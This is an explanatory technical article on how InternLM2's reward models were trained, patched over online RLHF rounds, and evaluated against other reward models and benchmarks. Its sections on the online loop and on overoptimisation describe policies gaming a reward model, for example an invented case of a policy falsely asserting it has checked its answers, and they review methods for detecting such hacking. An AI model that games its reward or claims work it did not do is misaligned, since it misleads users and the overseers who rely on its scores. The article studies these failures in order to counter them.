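multiplied by λ = 0.02. At x = 0 the penalty is −3.22, or −0.064 after weighting. At x = 4.9 it is 0.01, or 0.0002 after weighting. The negative value has no significance, because training responds only to changes. Those are tiny near the middle of the range and abrupt at its edges: the weighted slope is 0.004 at x = 2, 0.2 at x = 4.9 and 2 at x = 4.99. At 5 the penalty becomes infinite, hence the name barrier.

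The purpose is to avoid retuning PPO for each new reward model. PPO weighs the reward against the KL penalty with a fixed coefficient. If a new reward model ranks answers exactly as the old one did but spaces their scores twice as far apart, the KL penalty counts for half as much and the policy drifts further from its starting point. The size of the updates also changes, because InternLM2's version of PPO does not rescale its estimates of how much better each answer was than expected. COOL RLHF changes the reward model between rounds, so Cai and colleagues would have had to retune PPO repeatedly.

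Reward models with the same range can still differ in how widely their scores spread. One could put nearly all its scores between −1 and 1 and another between −4 and 4, and both would stay within the barrier's limits. Cai and colleagues do not publish the score distributions of successive reward models, which would show how well the penalty worked. The penalty also applies only during training, and the output layer has no upper limit, so an answer unlike anything in the training data could still score above 5.

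With the published settings, the focal loss may do much to limit how far apart scores move, which is also the barrier's role. For a single pair that every annotator labels the same way, the plain loss would push the scores apart until the barrier stopped them at a gap of about 5.2. The focal loss pushes so weakly on easy pairs that the gap would stop growing at about 2.8, with both scores far from the barrier's limits. This calculation applies the penalty in full to both scores and treats the pair in isolation, which no real training run does. The model card's example is consistent with this estimate. Asked for its name, an assistant that introduces itself scores 0.77 and one that replies "I have no idea" scores −2.22, a gap of 2.99.

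### Did the changes help?

Cai and colleagues write that the two changes make the reward model more robust and consistent, but they publish no experiment that isolates the effect of either one. Their only reward-model ablation tests the conditional prompts. They chose λ after preliminary experiments but do not report the results. XTuner's documentation repeats the reasons for the changes but adds no comparison.

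Liu and colleagues ran the missing test of the focal loss. They trained Gemma-2-27B on their 80,000 pairs with eight losses, including InternLM2's, and measured preference accuracy on RewardBench.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Standard focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| InternLM2's focal ranking loss | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
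| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

InternLM2's focal loss scored 0.4 points lower than the plain loss, with a small gain in reasoning and a larger drop in chat. Liu and colleagues concluded that the plain loss was the best overall. Without repeated runs, a 0.4-point difference is weak evidence that the focal loss does harm, but the result gives no reason to think it helps.

However, the test did not favour the focal loss. Cai and colleagues designed it for a large data set with too many easy pairs, and Liu and colleagues had already filtered theirs, in part by removing safety pairs that were easy for an early version of their model. The focal loss could help more on InternLM2's 2.4 million less carefully selected pairs, but wrong labels could also do more damage. A fair test would be to train the same model on those pairs with each loss, which only the laboratory can do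 because it has not released the data.

Nobody appears to have tested the barrier. Liu and colleagues call InternLM2's loss "focal loss with penalty", but they mean the penalty on near-ties, and their formula leaves the barrier out. The closest evidence is the result for cross-entropy loss, which also fixes the scale, by pushing every preferred answer above zero and every rejected one below it. That loss reduced accuracy by more than six points, probably because the worse of two good answers should still get a good score. InternLM2's barrier lets both answers stay on the same side of zero. It is a much looser constraint and probably reduces accuracy very little.

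### The implementation in XTuner

The laboratory built the same losses into the XTuner toolkit, so anyone with preference data can use them. XTuner adds a special reward token to the end of each conversation and computes the loss only from the output at that token. It avoids padding by packing preferred and rejected answers of different lengths into one long sequence, with an attention method that keeps them separate. For users with less memory, it can train the new output layer in full while adapting the language model through QLoRA, which freezes a compressed copy of the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It can also split very long texts across several processors.

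The documents differ slightly on which software produced the original reward models. Cai and colleagues say they used InternEvo, the laboratory's large-scale training framework, for RLHF, while XTuner's documentation says the reward models in the technical report were trained with XTuner. InternLM describes the released 20-billion-parameter model as the one used to train InternLM2-Chat. The laboratory may have used both tools or retrained the models for release. The model card *POLAR 7B Base* also directs users to XTuner for fine-tuning the laboratory's later reward model.

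## How does the online loop try to stop reward hacking?

Cai and colleagues revised the reward model over three rounds of PPO to give the policy less chance to exploit the reward model's errors. On what they call the fast path, they put together a few dozen preference pairs to counter each exploit they noticed. On the slow path, professional annotators compared answers from recent policies, and the team used their labels to revise the reward model more broadly, sometimes a round or more later.

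### One round, step by step

Each round starts with a PPO run against the current reward model. The policy drifts towards answers that score highly, and Cai and colleagues write that exploits then usually become easy to detect. After the run, the team looks for a hacking pattern, a feature that raises the score without improving the answer. It compares answers from early and late in the run and builds preference pairs that expose the pattern. It then adds 20 to 100 of these pairs to the reward model's training data, which Cai and colleagues report is enough to suppress the pattern significantly.

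Meanwhile, annotators compare answers from the SFT model, an early PPO checkpoint and a late one. Their labels should make the reward model more reliable among high-scoring answers, which are scarce in the original data. Labelling takes time, so each round uses only the labels that exist when it starts. Labels for first-round answers might not reach the reward model until the third round, and labels for third-round answers may have come too late to affect the released chat models.

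Over the three rounds, the team gathered "thousands" of patches and online preference labels. Cai and colleagues do not give the number of each or the number of patterns they found. They also do not say whether each revision trained a new reward model on all the data or continued training the old one. At 400 tokens per prompt and answer, 100 pairs fill only about five training batches, and there are 24,000 times as many pairs in the original 2.4 million. If the team mixed the new pairs in, the focal loss would have helped them affect training despite their small number, because it reduces the influence of easy pairs.

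### An invented hacking pattern

Suppose, for illustration, that annotators liked answers in which the model checked its work. The reward model has learned a shortcut from their labels and adds 0.8 to the score of any answer that ends "I have checked this answer and it is correct." The SFT model writes that sentence in 1% of its answers, but by the end of the first PPO run the policy writes it in 90%, whether or not it has checked anything.

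Someone reading the late answers notices the sentence. For each of 50 queries, the team pairs an early answer that lacks it with a late answer that has it. On one query, the early answer scores 1.3 and the late one 2.1. The team labels the early answer as better, but the reward model gives that label a probability of only σ(1.3 − 2.1), or 0.31. Training on the 50 pairs closes the gap in scores and perhaps reverses it, so PPO no longer reinforces the sentence in the second round.

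The patch could also do harm, because late answers contain real improvements as well as the sentence. If they are more complete, for example, 50 labels in favour of the early answers may teach the reward model to penalise completeness. The safest pairs would be identical except for the pattern, but Cai and colleagues do not describe how they selected or edited theirs. The policy might also switch to a paraphrase that the patch does not cover, such as "These figures are verified". The team would then have to notice the new wording and add another patch.

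On the slow path, annotators compare answers without knowing about the sentence. They may catch a fault the team hasn't identified, such as a growing tendency to state guesses as facts. But if they find the sentence reassuring, as the original annotators did, their labels will strengthen the exploit.

### The PPO settings

Of the four models in the PPO stage, training changes only the policy and the critic.

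| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Queries | about 200,000, in about 400 iterations |
| KL coefficient | 0.01 |
| Weight of the pretraining loss | 0.5 |
| Pretraining data | about half the volume of the PPO data |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 for the policy, 0.000005 for the critic |
| Advantage parameter λ | 0.99 |
| Sampling threshold (top-p) | 0.9 |
| Critic warm-up | 50 iterations, with the policy frozen |

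That makes about 500 queries per iteration. Cai and colleagues do not say whether the totals cover one round or all three. They used validation sets to choose which checkpoints to release, but do not name the measure.

The pretraining loss trains the policy to predict ordinary text, which helps it keep what it learned before RLHF. The parameter λ, which is unrelated to the penalty weight in the reward model's loss, controls how PPO estimates whether an answer did better than expected. At 0.99 the estimate depends mostly on the reward the answer received, and at lower values it would depend more on the critic's estimates partway through the answer. Top-p sampling chooses each token from only the most likely candidates, which together hold 90 per cent of the probability.

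A KL coefficient of 0.01 does little to restrain an exploit like the one in the invented example. If the policy goes from writing the sentence in 1% of answers to writing it in almost all of them, the penalty is about 0.01 × ln 100, or 0.05 per answer, while the sentence adds 0.8 to the reward. With these settings, preventing such exploits depends almost entirely on the reward model.

The critic starts as a copy of the reward model without the output layer. During the warm-up, it learns to predict rewards while the policy stays fixed, because a critic with erratic estimates could damage the policy early on. Cai and colleagues compared starting the critic from the reward model with starting it from the SFT model. The critic started from the reward model had higher losses in the first few iterations, but after about 20 iterations its losses were consistently lower and the policy trained with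 it earned higher rewards.

The InternLM2 Technical Report suggests that the critic's early losses reflect a difference between reward modelling and the critic's task, and that the critic later benefits from what the reward model learned about assessing answers. The tasks do differ, since the critic must estimate the score before the answer is finished and without the conditional prompt. The ablation is good evidence that the critic learned its own task better, but weaker evidence that the policy's answers improved, because reward hacking also raises reward. A better critic makes PPO more effective at raising the score, including by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

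### Evidence for the patches

Cai and colleagues say that 20 to 100 pairs are enough, but they present no evidence for this. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives an example of a hacking pattern, reports how often one appeared before and after a patch, or compares three rounds with one. The benchmark scores of the finished chat models reflect all of COOL RLHF, so they do not show how much the patches contributed. Cai and colleagues also credit the online loop with part of the stability of their PPO training, again without a comparison.

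Testing the claim would not have required many resources. The team could have counted how often a pattern appeared in answers to new queries, patched one copy of the reward model, and run the next round against both the patched and unpatched copies. Measuring preference accuracy on unrelated pairs would have revealed side effects. The claim is still plausible, because a large model can usually learn a pattern from a few dozen examples if someone can describe it in a sentence.

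The greater weakness is that the fast path can repair only the faults someone notices. A stock phrase in nine answers out of ten is easy to notice, but an invented reference looks real until someone looks it up, and a policy that agrees with users' mistakes may seem polite. The slow path will not correct such faults either if annotators miss them.

Developers can also notice a pattern without finding its cause. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes policies that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this habit to their data collection. Annotators had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the model learned what to avoid but not how to reply thoughtfully to a sensitive question. A patch against the word "therapy" would not have filled that gap.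 The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF, and they planned to collect examples of the best possible reply.

### Tests of repeated updating

The slow path follows a method from the same Anthropic paper. The researchers had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of high-scoring answers in the training data. They collected comparisons of answers from their best RLHF policies, mixed these with the older data, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated the process. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, they gathered answers from several checkpoints at once, much as InternLM2's annotators later compared answers from three stages of training. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to reproducing this kind of training with open tools, gives the usual explanation for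 why the method works, which is that fresh answers extend the data to cover the kinds of answers the policy has newly begun to produce.

Anthropic's researchers also ran a controlled comparison of two policies trained only for helpfulness, which differed only in the data used to train their reward models. The first reward model was trained on about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The second used the same number, split equally between original comparisons, comparisons of answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons of answers from the online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. The experiment shows that the source of the data matters as well as the amount, but it doesn't separate the effect of the online answers from that of the answers picked by the earlier reward model. It also cannot detect exploits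 that work on crowdworkers, because crowdworkers both supplied the labels and judged the result.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the repeated loop directly. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models being tested had 70 or 160 million. In each of four iterations, the gold model labelled pairs of new answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran PPO against it.

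The loop reduced overoptimisation but did not end it. In the first iteration, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats (the natural unit of KL divergence) from its starting point. By the fourth, the score stayed positive at those distances for every way of combining the preference data, as long as each policy started afresh from the SFT model. Reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs did much better than those of the first iteration, so fresh answers helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. Pooling all the pairs worked best. Most of the improvement came within three iterations, and a small gap between the measured and the gold reward remained after four. The two scores still diverged when the policy moved far from its start, which averages did not fully show.

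Wolf and colleagues found that the starting point of each new policy strongly affected the results. Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous iteration overoptimised again in the second iteration and did not recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

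Patching the reward model may not repair a policy that has already learned an exploit. PPO learns by comparing answers, and if the policy uses the exploit almost every time, it rarely produces the alternative that should now score higher. Cai and colleagues write that their policy starts from the SFT model, but they do not say whether it did so in every round. They did use all the human labels they had on earlier policies' answers, in line with the approach that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

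The experiment favours the loop in some respects. The gold model labels consistently and immediately, whereas human annotators disagree and take time. The first reward model was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, so it had a lot of room to improve, while InternLM2's started with up to 2.4 million. The models were also very small by 2025 standards. Wolf and colleagues did not test anything like the fast path, and the effect of a few dozen targeted pairs has not been measured.

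### Updating at every step

Even with frequent rounds, the reward model stays fixed while PPO runs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that updates part of the reward model at every training step without new human labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes as it processes an answer. In a preliminary analysis, the hidden states of two answers were more similar when people had given both answers the same label, especially in the deeper layers.

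R2M works in four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to a query and passes its final-layer hidden states to the reward model.
2. A small attention module combines these states with the reward model's own representation of each answer. The original representation dominates at first, and the combined one gains weight as training goes on.
3. The training algorithm updates the policy with the resulting scores.
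4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each query form a new preference pair. R2M updates the attention module and the output layer on these pairs and leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged, so each update is cheap.

The loss in the last step is 70 per cent Bradley-Terry and 30 per cent a term that spreads out the scores within each group. The second term is included because the answers grow so similar late in training that their scores nearly coincide.

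Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no critic. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline, the length-corrected win rate was 28.4 per cent with a frozen reward model and 34.5 per cent with R2M. The average answer also became shorter, so padding does not explain the improvement. When random noise replaced the hidden states, the win rate fell to 25.4 per cent, which shows that the states carried useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent.

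R2M treats its own ranking as correct, so it could reinforce mistakes in that ranking. In the invented example, the answer with the empty assurance would often score highest, and R2M would label it the winner. The term that spreads the scores would then widen the gap further. Huang and colleagues argue that this term has no effect when all the answers in a group score the same, and that random errors cancel out on average. Neither argument covers an exploit, which is a consistent error.

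One comparison in the R2M paper suggests that the danger is real. A simpler version updated only the output layer on self-made pairs, without the hidden states. It raised the chat win rate to 31.0 per cent, but lowered the win rate on summarising Reddit posts from 75.3 to 66.9 per cent. Full R2M reached 81.6 per cent on the same summarising task. The policy's hidden states therefore seem to make the self-made labels more accurate by supplying information that the reward model lacked. They may not help when they also fail to distinguish an exploit from a good answer. When the reward model is confidently wrong, it still needs correct labels from another source, which both of InternLM2's paths provide.

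### Prevention inside the reward model

Two methods from 2024 try to prevent the reward model from learning exploitable shortcuts. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) deal with length, the most common shortcut. They object to repeated rounds of labelling because these are costly and work only if the labels are good. Their reward model has two output layers, one trained to track an answer's length and the other to score quality without any correlation with length. They discard the length score before reinforcement learning.

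The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while preference accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. But the low correlation did not mean the bias had gone, because when the better answer was shorter, the new reward model was right just 45.4 per cent of the time, up from 39.3 but still worse than guessing. The method also requires developers to know the shortcut in advance and be able to measure it. Chen and colleagues left other kinds of hacking to future work.

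The method in *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) works without anyone having to identify the shortcut. Its reward model compresses each prompt and answer into a short internal code before scoring the answer. Training rewards the code for predicting people's preferences and penalises it for carrying other information about the text, so incidental features tend to drop out. In a simulation with a gold reward model, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the preference pairs. The policy trained against an ordinary reward model overoptimised badly, while the gold score of the policy trained with InfoRM kept rising. The method protects only against features that do not help to predict the labels, so it would not remove the invented sentence, which annotators did favour.

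InfoRM may be more useful to an online loop as a way to detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues found that overoptimised policies produce many answers whose codes lie far from those of the SFT model's answers, and turned this distance into an index that can trigger early stopping. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that the codes of hacked answers lie well away from those of both SFT answers and normal RLHF answers. GPT-4 labelled the hacked answers, so the result covers only exploits that GPT-4 can recognise. A team could still use the index to choose which answers to read after each PPO run, and so find patterns for the fast path that they would otherwise have missed.

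## What did the method change in the finished chat models?

After RLHF, the InternLM2 chat models scored much higher on tests graded by a judge model, a language model that compares or marks open-ended answers. On tests with fixed answers or automatic checks, most scores changed only slightly, some rising and others falling. The scores below are from the technical report and date from early 2024.

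| Test | What it measures | 7B SFT | 7B RLHF | 20B SFT | 20B RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | English questions, judged (win rate, %) | 6.9 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| CompassArena | Chinese questions, judged (win rate, %) | 14.1 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 31.4 |
| AlignBench | Chinese questions, judged (out of 10) | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| MT-Bench | two-turn conversations, judged (out of 10) | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
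| IFEval | obeying explicit instructions | 48.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
| LongBench code | code in long documents | 43.5 | 36.4 | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| MMLU | exam questions in English | 63.8 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| CMMLU | exam questions in Chinese | 63.2 | 63.0 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| TriviaQA | factual questions | 51.4 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.9 |
| BBH | reasoning | 60.9 | 61.2 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 68.8 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 79.6 |
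| HumanEval | short Python programs | 61.6 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 67.7 |
| MBPP | short Python programs | 47.5 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 65.8 |
| CIBench | data analysis with tools | 39.9 | 48.9 | 46.4 | 55.4 |

The 7-billion-parameter model after RLHF beat the 20-billion-parameter SFT model before RLHF on all four judged tests, but the larger model still scored higher on MMLU, TriviaQA, BBH and GSM8K. RLHF therefore seems to have changed how the models answered more than it changed what they knew or could work out.

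AlignBench's category scores support this reading. On knowledge questions, the 7B model's score rose from 5.83 to 7.12 and the 20B model's from 6.41 to 8.02, although neither model improved on Chinese exam questions. On reasoning, the 7B model's score rose by almost half, from 3.51 to 5.22, while its BBH score barely changed. The judge may have rewarded fuller or better-organised answers. Or RLHF may have taught the models to use in conversation knowledge that they had previously shown only in multiple-choice tests, which would be a real improvement.

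### Obeying explicit instructions

IFEval checks whether an answer obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as writing in lower case or using certain keywords. It has 541 questions, so the 7B model's loss of 2.6 points could be due to chance, but the 20B model's loss of 6.5 points probably isn't.

The InternLM2 report obscures this decline. Cai and colleagues conclude that InternLM2 maintains a leading position on IFEval among models of similar size, but the scores they cite, 48.5 and 48.7, are those of the SFT models. The finished 20B model scored 42.2, the lowest of the six models in its size group. InternLM's documentation also recommends the finished chat models for their better instruction following. That may be true of ordinary conversation, but the IFEval results show the opposite.

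The decline is surprising because the reward model's training data included formatted output. But a reward model may score a good answer highly even if it breaks a rule about keywords. A longer answer can also break such rules in more places. Cai and colleagues do not say which kinds of instruction the RLHF models failed to follow, so readers cannot check either explanation against their results.

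### Do judges simply prefer longer answers?

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. A win rate of 50 per cent means that the judge rates the two equally. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that length can easily alter the win rate. The baseline model's own win rate fell to 22.9 per cent when they asked it to be as concise as possible, and rose to 64.3 per cent when they asked for as much detail as possible.

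To correct for length, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's decisions. It puts the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to question x at

σ(q + φ tanh(Δ/s) + d(x)),

where σ is the same sigmoid as in the Bradley-Terry loss. The first term, q, is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline, and d(x) adjusts for the difficulty of the question. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the judge's response to length. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. Setting Δ to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

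Suppose q is −1.5, φ is 0.8, every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the questions are equally difficult. The length term adds 0.61, so the model wins 29 per cent of the time. Without that term, it would win 18 per cent.

The correction greatly changed the leaderboard of March 2024. An open model from Snorkel had a raw win rate of 34.9 per cent with answers averaging 2,616 characters, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 had 15.8 per cent with answers averaging 1,140. Their length-controlled rates were almost equal, at 30.0 and 30.2 per cent. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which Dubois and colleagues regard as consistent with such models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

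InternLM2-Chat belongs to the same class of models, but Cai and colleagues report only raw win rates, not answer lengths. The experiments with prompts roughly indicate how much length could explain. Asking for detail multiplied the raw win rate of GPT-3.5 by 1.4 and that of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, by nearly 1.6. RLHF multiplied InternLM2's win rate by 1.6 at 7B and by 2.7 at 20B. Longer answers alone could plausibly account for most of the 7B model's gain. They could probably do the same for the 20B model only if its answers were very short before RLHF, since Claude 2.1's win rate rose by a similar factor when the prompt asked for detailed answers instead of concise ones.

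If the RLHF models did write longer answers, the reward model is the likely cause. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that the better a reward model was at preferring concise good answers to verbose bad ones, the more its policy's win rate improved under length control. Neither the loss for InternLM2's reward model nor the published PPO settings include a length penalty.

But a preference for length is not always a mistake, because longer answers often contain more useful information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on several kinds of answer that GPT-4 had written to AlpacaEval's questions. People preferred the concise answers to the standard reference answers only 10.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4, as judge, gave them a raw win rate of 16.0 per cent, and controlling for length raised this to 35.2, much further from the human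 figure. For answers written to be of high quality, the win rate was 66.7 per cent from people, 70.2 from GPT-4 and 49.4 after length control. When the researchers compared the concise answers with references of similar length, the human win rate rose to 29.6 per cent, which shows that people, too, were responding to length or to the information that comes with it.

Across 38 models, Dubois and colleagues found that raw win rates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Controlling for length raised the correlation to 0.98. InternLM2's raw win rates may therefore be a fair guide to which version human raters would choose, though raters can also favour padded answers. Tatsu Lab warns in its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* that it is unclear whether more verbose answers are more useful in practice.

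Length can still affect the score after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length of one model's answers moved its length-controlled win rate between 23 and 29 per cent. It is more informative to publish both the raw and length-controlled rates, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) does, along with the average answer length.

### Did RLHF cost the models other skills?

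Fine-tuning can weaken abilities that the training signal doesn't cover. Cai and colleagues included the pretraining loss to prevent this, and for the two larger models they mostly succeeded. The smallest model fared worse. According to InternLM's documentation, the 1.8-billion-parameter model lost ground on six of seven tests after RLHF:

| Test | 1.8B SFT | 1.8B RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 47.1 | 44.1 |
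| AGIEval (exam questions) | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| BBH | 35.2 | 34.3 |
| GSM8K | 39.7 | 34.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| HumanEval | 32.9 | 29.3 |
| MBPP | 23.2 | 27.0 |

The larger models improved on GSM8K, while the small model lost 5.4 points. A bigger model may learn a new style with less damage to its other abilities, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The gains are also modest. GSM8K has about 1,300 questions, so an increase of about two points could be due to chance, although this is less likely to happen for both models. The 7B model's decline on HumanEval amounts to only four of the 164 tasks.

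Scores on LongBench code fell further, and at both model sizes. This accounts for about 60 per cent of the 2.0-point drop in each model's overall LongBench average. The models probably didn't lose programming ability in general, because both improved on MBPP. They may have lost an ability specific to long files, or surrounded the requested code with explanations that lowered their scores. Reading the released models' outputs could show which happened.

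Both models gained nine points on CIBench, a test developed by the InternLM team in which models analyse data in a series of linked steps using a Python notebook. The 7B model's score on the Chinese version rose from 27.8 to 40.7. These gains are evidence that the policy did not merely learn to please a judge at the expense of other skills. Scores on T-Eval, another test of tool use, changed by no more than 0.3 points, so RLHF did not improve tool use in general. Cai and colleagues don't explain the CIBench gain, but the reward model had learned from preferences about code and mathematics, which may have helped with data analysis.

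The InternLM2 report deserves credit for testing the same models so widely. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) criticises researchers who fine-tune a finished chat model on a narrow set of conversations and report only its higher AlpacaEval score, because that leaves out where the model has become worse. In the InternLM2 report, readers can find the declines by comparing adjacent rows.

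### Which part of the method deserves the credit?

Cai and colleagues credit COOL RLHF with large gains in conversation. But the SFT and RLHF models differ by the entire reinforcement learning stage, so ordinary PPO with a fixed, unconditional reward model might have produced much of the same improvement.

Measuring the effect of each change separately would take four PPO runs from the same SFT model: one with neither change, one with only the conditional prompts, one with only the repeated updates to the reward model, and one with both. Each run should use the same number of queries, since the effect of extra training could otherwise be mistaken for a benefit of the online loop. The existing ablation of the prompts measures the reward model's accuracy, but a more accurate reward model does not necessarily lead to a better chat model. Without such runs, the gains can be attributed only to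 the recipe as a whole.

### Are the chat models less harmful?

Cai and colleagues report no safety test of the chat models, although harmlessness was one of the two main qualities the conditional reward model was meant to reconcile. Tatsu Lab states that AlpacaEval does not evaluate safety. The reward model's accuracy on harmlessness pairs measures how well it judges other models' answers, so it does not establish that the chat models are safe either. A chat model trained with this reward model could still comply with harmful requests unlike those in the pairs.

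The direction of any change is hard to guess. Cai and colleagues had screened the 10 million SFT examples for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the SFT models may have refused many dangerous requests before RLHF began. RLHF could have strengthened that tendency, or weakened it if fuller answers to risky questions scored higher under the helpfulness prompts.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) had already made the missing comparison for other models, testing its SFT and RLHF models against ChatGPT on harmlessness with GPT-4 as the judge. After RLHF, the share of comparisons lost to ChatGPT fell from 45 to 24 per cent for the English model and from 37 to 29 per cent for the Chinese one. This shows that RLHF can improve harmlessness as judged by GPT-4, but the models and training recipe were different from InternLM's.

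For InternLM2, a similar comparison would need to include innocent requests that sound dangerous, to detect a policy that scores well on harmlessness by refusing too much.

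## How good are the released InternLM2-Reward models?

The released reward models ranked answers well by the standards of mid-2024. When other researchers later trained newer policies against these models, the policies improved at open-ended chat but often got worse at coding, mathematics and multilingual questions.

### The release

InternLM released three reward models on 19 July 2024, with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters. It trained all three on preference pairs in English and Chinese. InternLM had already used the 20B model to train InternLM2-Chat. The 20B model's card gives sample code for best-of-n sampling, in which a 7B chat model writes ten answers and the reward model picks one. InternLM hoped releasing three sizes would help others study how reward models improve with scale.

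The weights are free for academic research, and companies can apply for a free commercial licence. Dou and colleagues list the 7B and 20B models under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but according to the model card, that licence covers only the code.

InternLM did not release the preference data. A Hugging Face user, zolicsaki, asked about it in *Great reward model, what dataset did you use to train?*, having noticed that the 20B model did very well on a public set of Chatbot Arena votes and wondered whether it was trained on them. InternLM replied that it had used a portion of the set, after removing toxic and unsafe conversations. High accuracy on those votes is therefore poor evidence that the model can judge unfamiliar data. The model card also leaves out which round of the online loop the weights come from, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the repairs they include.

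The smallest model later became the most downloaded. An early copy of InternLM's collection page lists about 1,000 downloads for each size, while a later copy lists 81,400 for the 1.8B model, 290 for the 7B and 210 for the 20B. A few automated systems could account for most of the 81,400, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people use the model.

### Scores on RewardBench

*RewardBench* (2024) measures preference accuracy, so guessing would score 50 per cent. InternLM reports these results:

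| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 80.6 | 95.0 | 58.1 | 81.8 | 87.4 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 86.6 | 98.6 | 66.7 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 89.5 | 98.6 | 74.1 | 89.4 | 95.7 |

The ordinary chat questions were too easy to separate the two larger models. About two thirds of the 20B model's lead over the 7B comes from hard chat, which includes adversarial pairs whose worse answer can look more appealing. The 1.8B model did only moderately better than guessing on hard chat.

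InternLM's overall scores are plain averages of the four categories. *RewardBench* also includes older preference data sets at half weight, which lowers the totals in its own table. An 8-billion-parameter preference model from the RLHFlow project scores 85.7 in that table but would score 87.1 by InternLM's method. The InternLM2 7B model therefore scored slightly lower than this similarly sized model, while the 20B model scored higher.

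InternLM left out the conditional system prompts, so these scores don't measure how well the conditional mechanism works. The scores might have been higher with the prompts, as they were in the ablation on other test sets. But scores obtained with a suitable prompt for each category would have been hard to compare with those of models that had no such prompts.

Newer reward models soon overtook the 20B model. By October 2024, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward had reached 94.1. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists it alongside Nvidia's older Nemotron-4-340B-Reward at 92.0 and Alibaba's own 72-billion-parameter reward model at 91.6. All three are much larger than the 20B model, but Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model also beat it, scoring 93.8.

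### Harder benchmarks

RewardBench's successors are harder. In *RM-Bench*, GPT-4o writes both the correct and the incorrect answer, so a reward model cannot succeed just by recognising the style of a stronger language model. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, one of the best at the time, averaged only 70.1 per cent, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward averaged 69.5. Models also scored much lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025) than on the first RewardBench, and the best models had their lowest scores in factual accuracy, mathematics and following precise instructions. The 20B model's score of 89.5 on the original benchmark therefore does not mean that it would choose correctly nine times out of ten on harder pairs.

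In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues at Berkeley (2024) tested the two larger InternLM2 reward models on their own benchmark. Four language models each answered every question 32 times, and automatic checks, such as running the code, marked each answer right or wrong. The reward models then had to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same language model. Because the test used no human votes, InternLM's use of Chatbot Arena data gave its models no obvious advantage.

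The 20B model averaged 63 per cent and the 7B model 60 per cent over five subjects. Both did best in mathematics, at 70 and 73 per cent, and were weak on graduate-level science, at 57 and 55. Compared with other reward models, the 20B did better than its RewardBench score would suggest:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Right answer chosen in the Berkeley test |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 88.3 | 69 |
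| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 89.5 | 63 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 61 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 86.6 | 60 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56 |

The two models with higher RewardBench scores fell behind it here, while Athene, which it had beaten on RewardBench, was well ahead.

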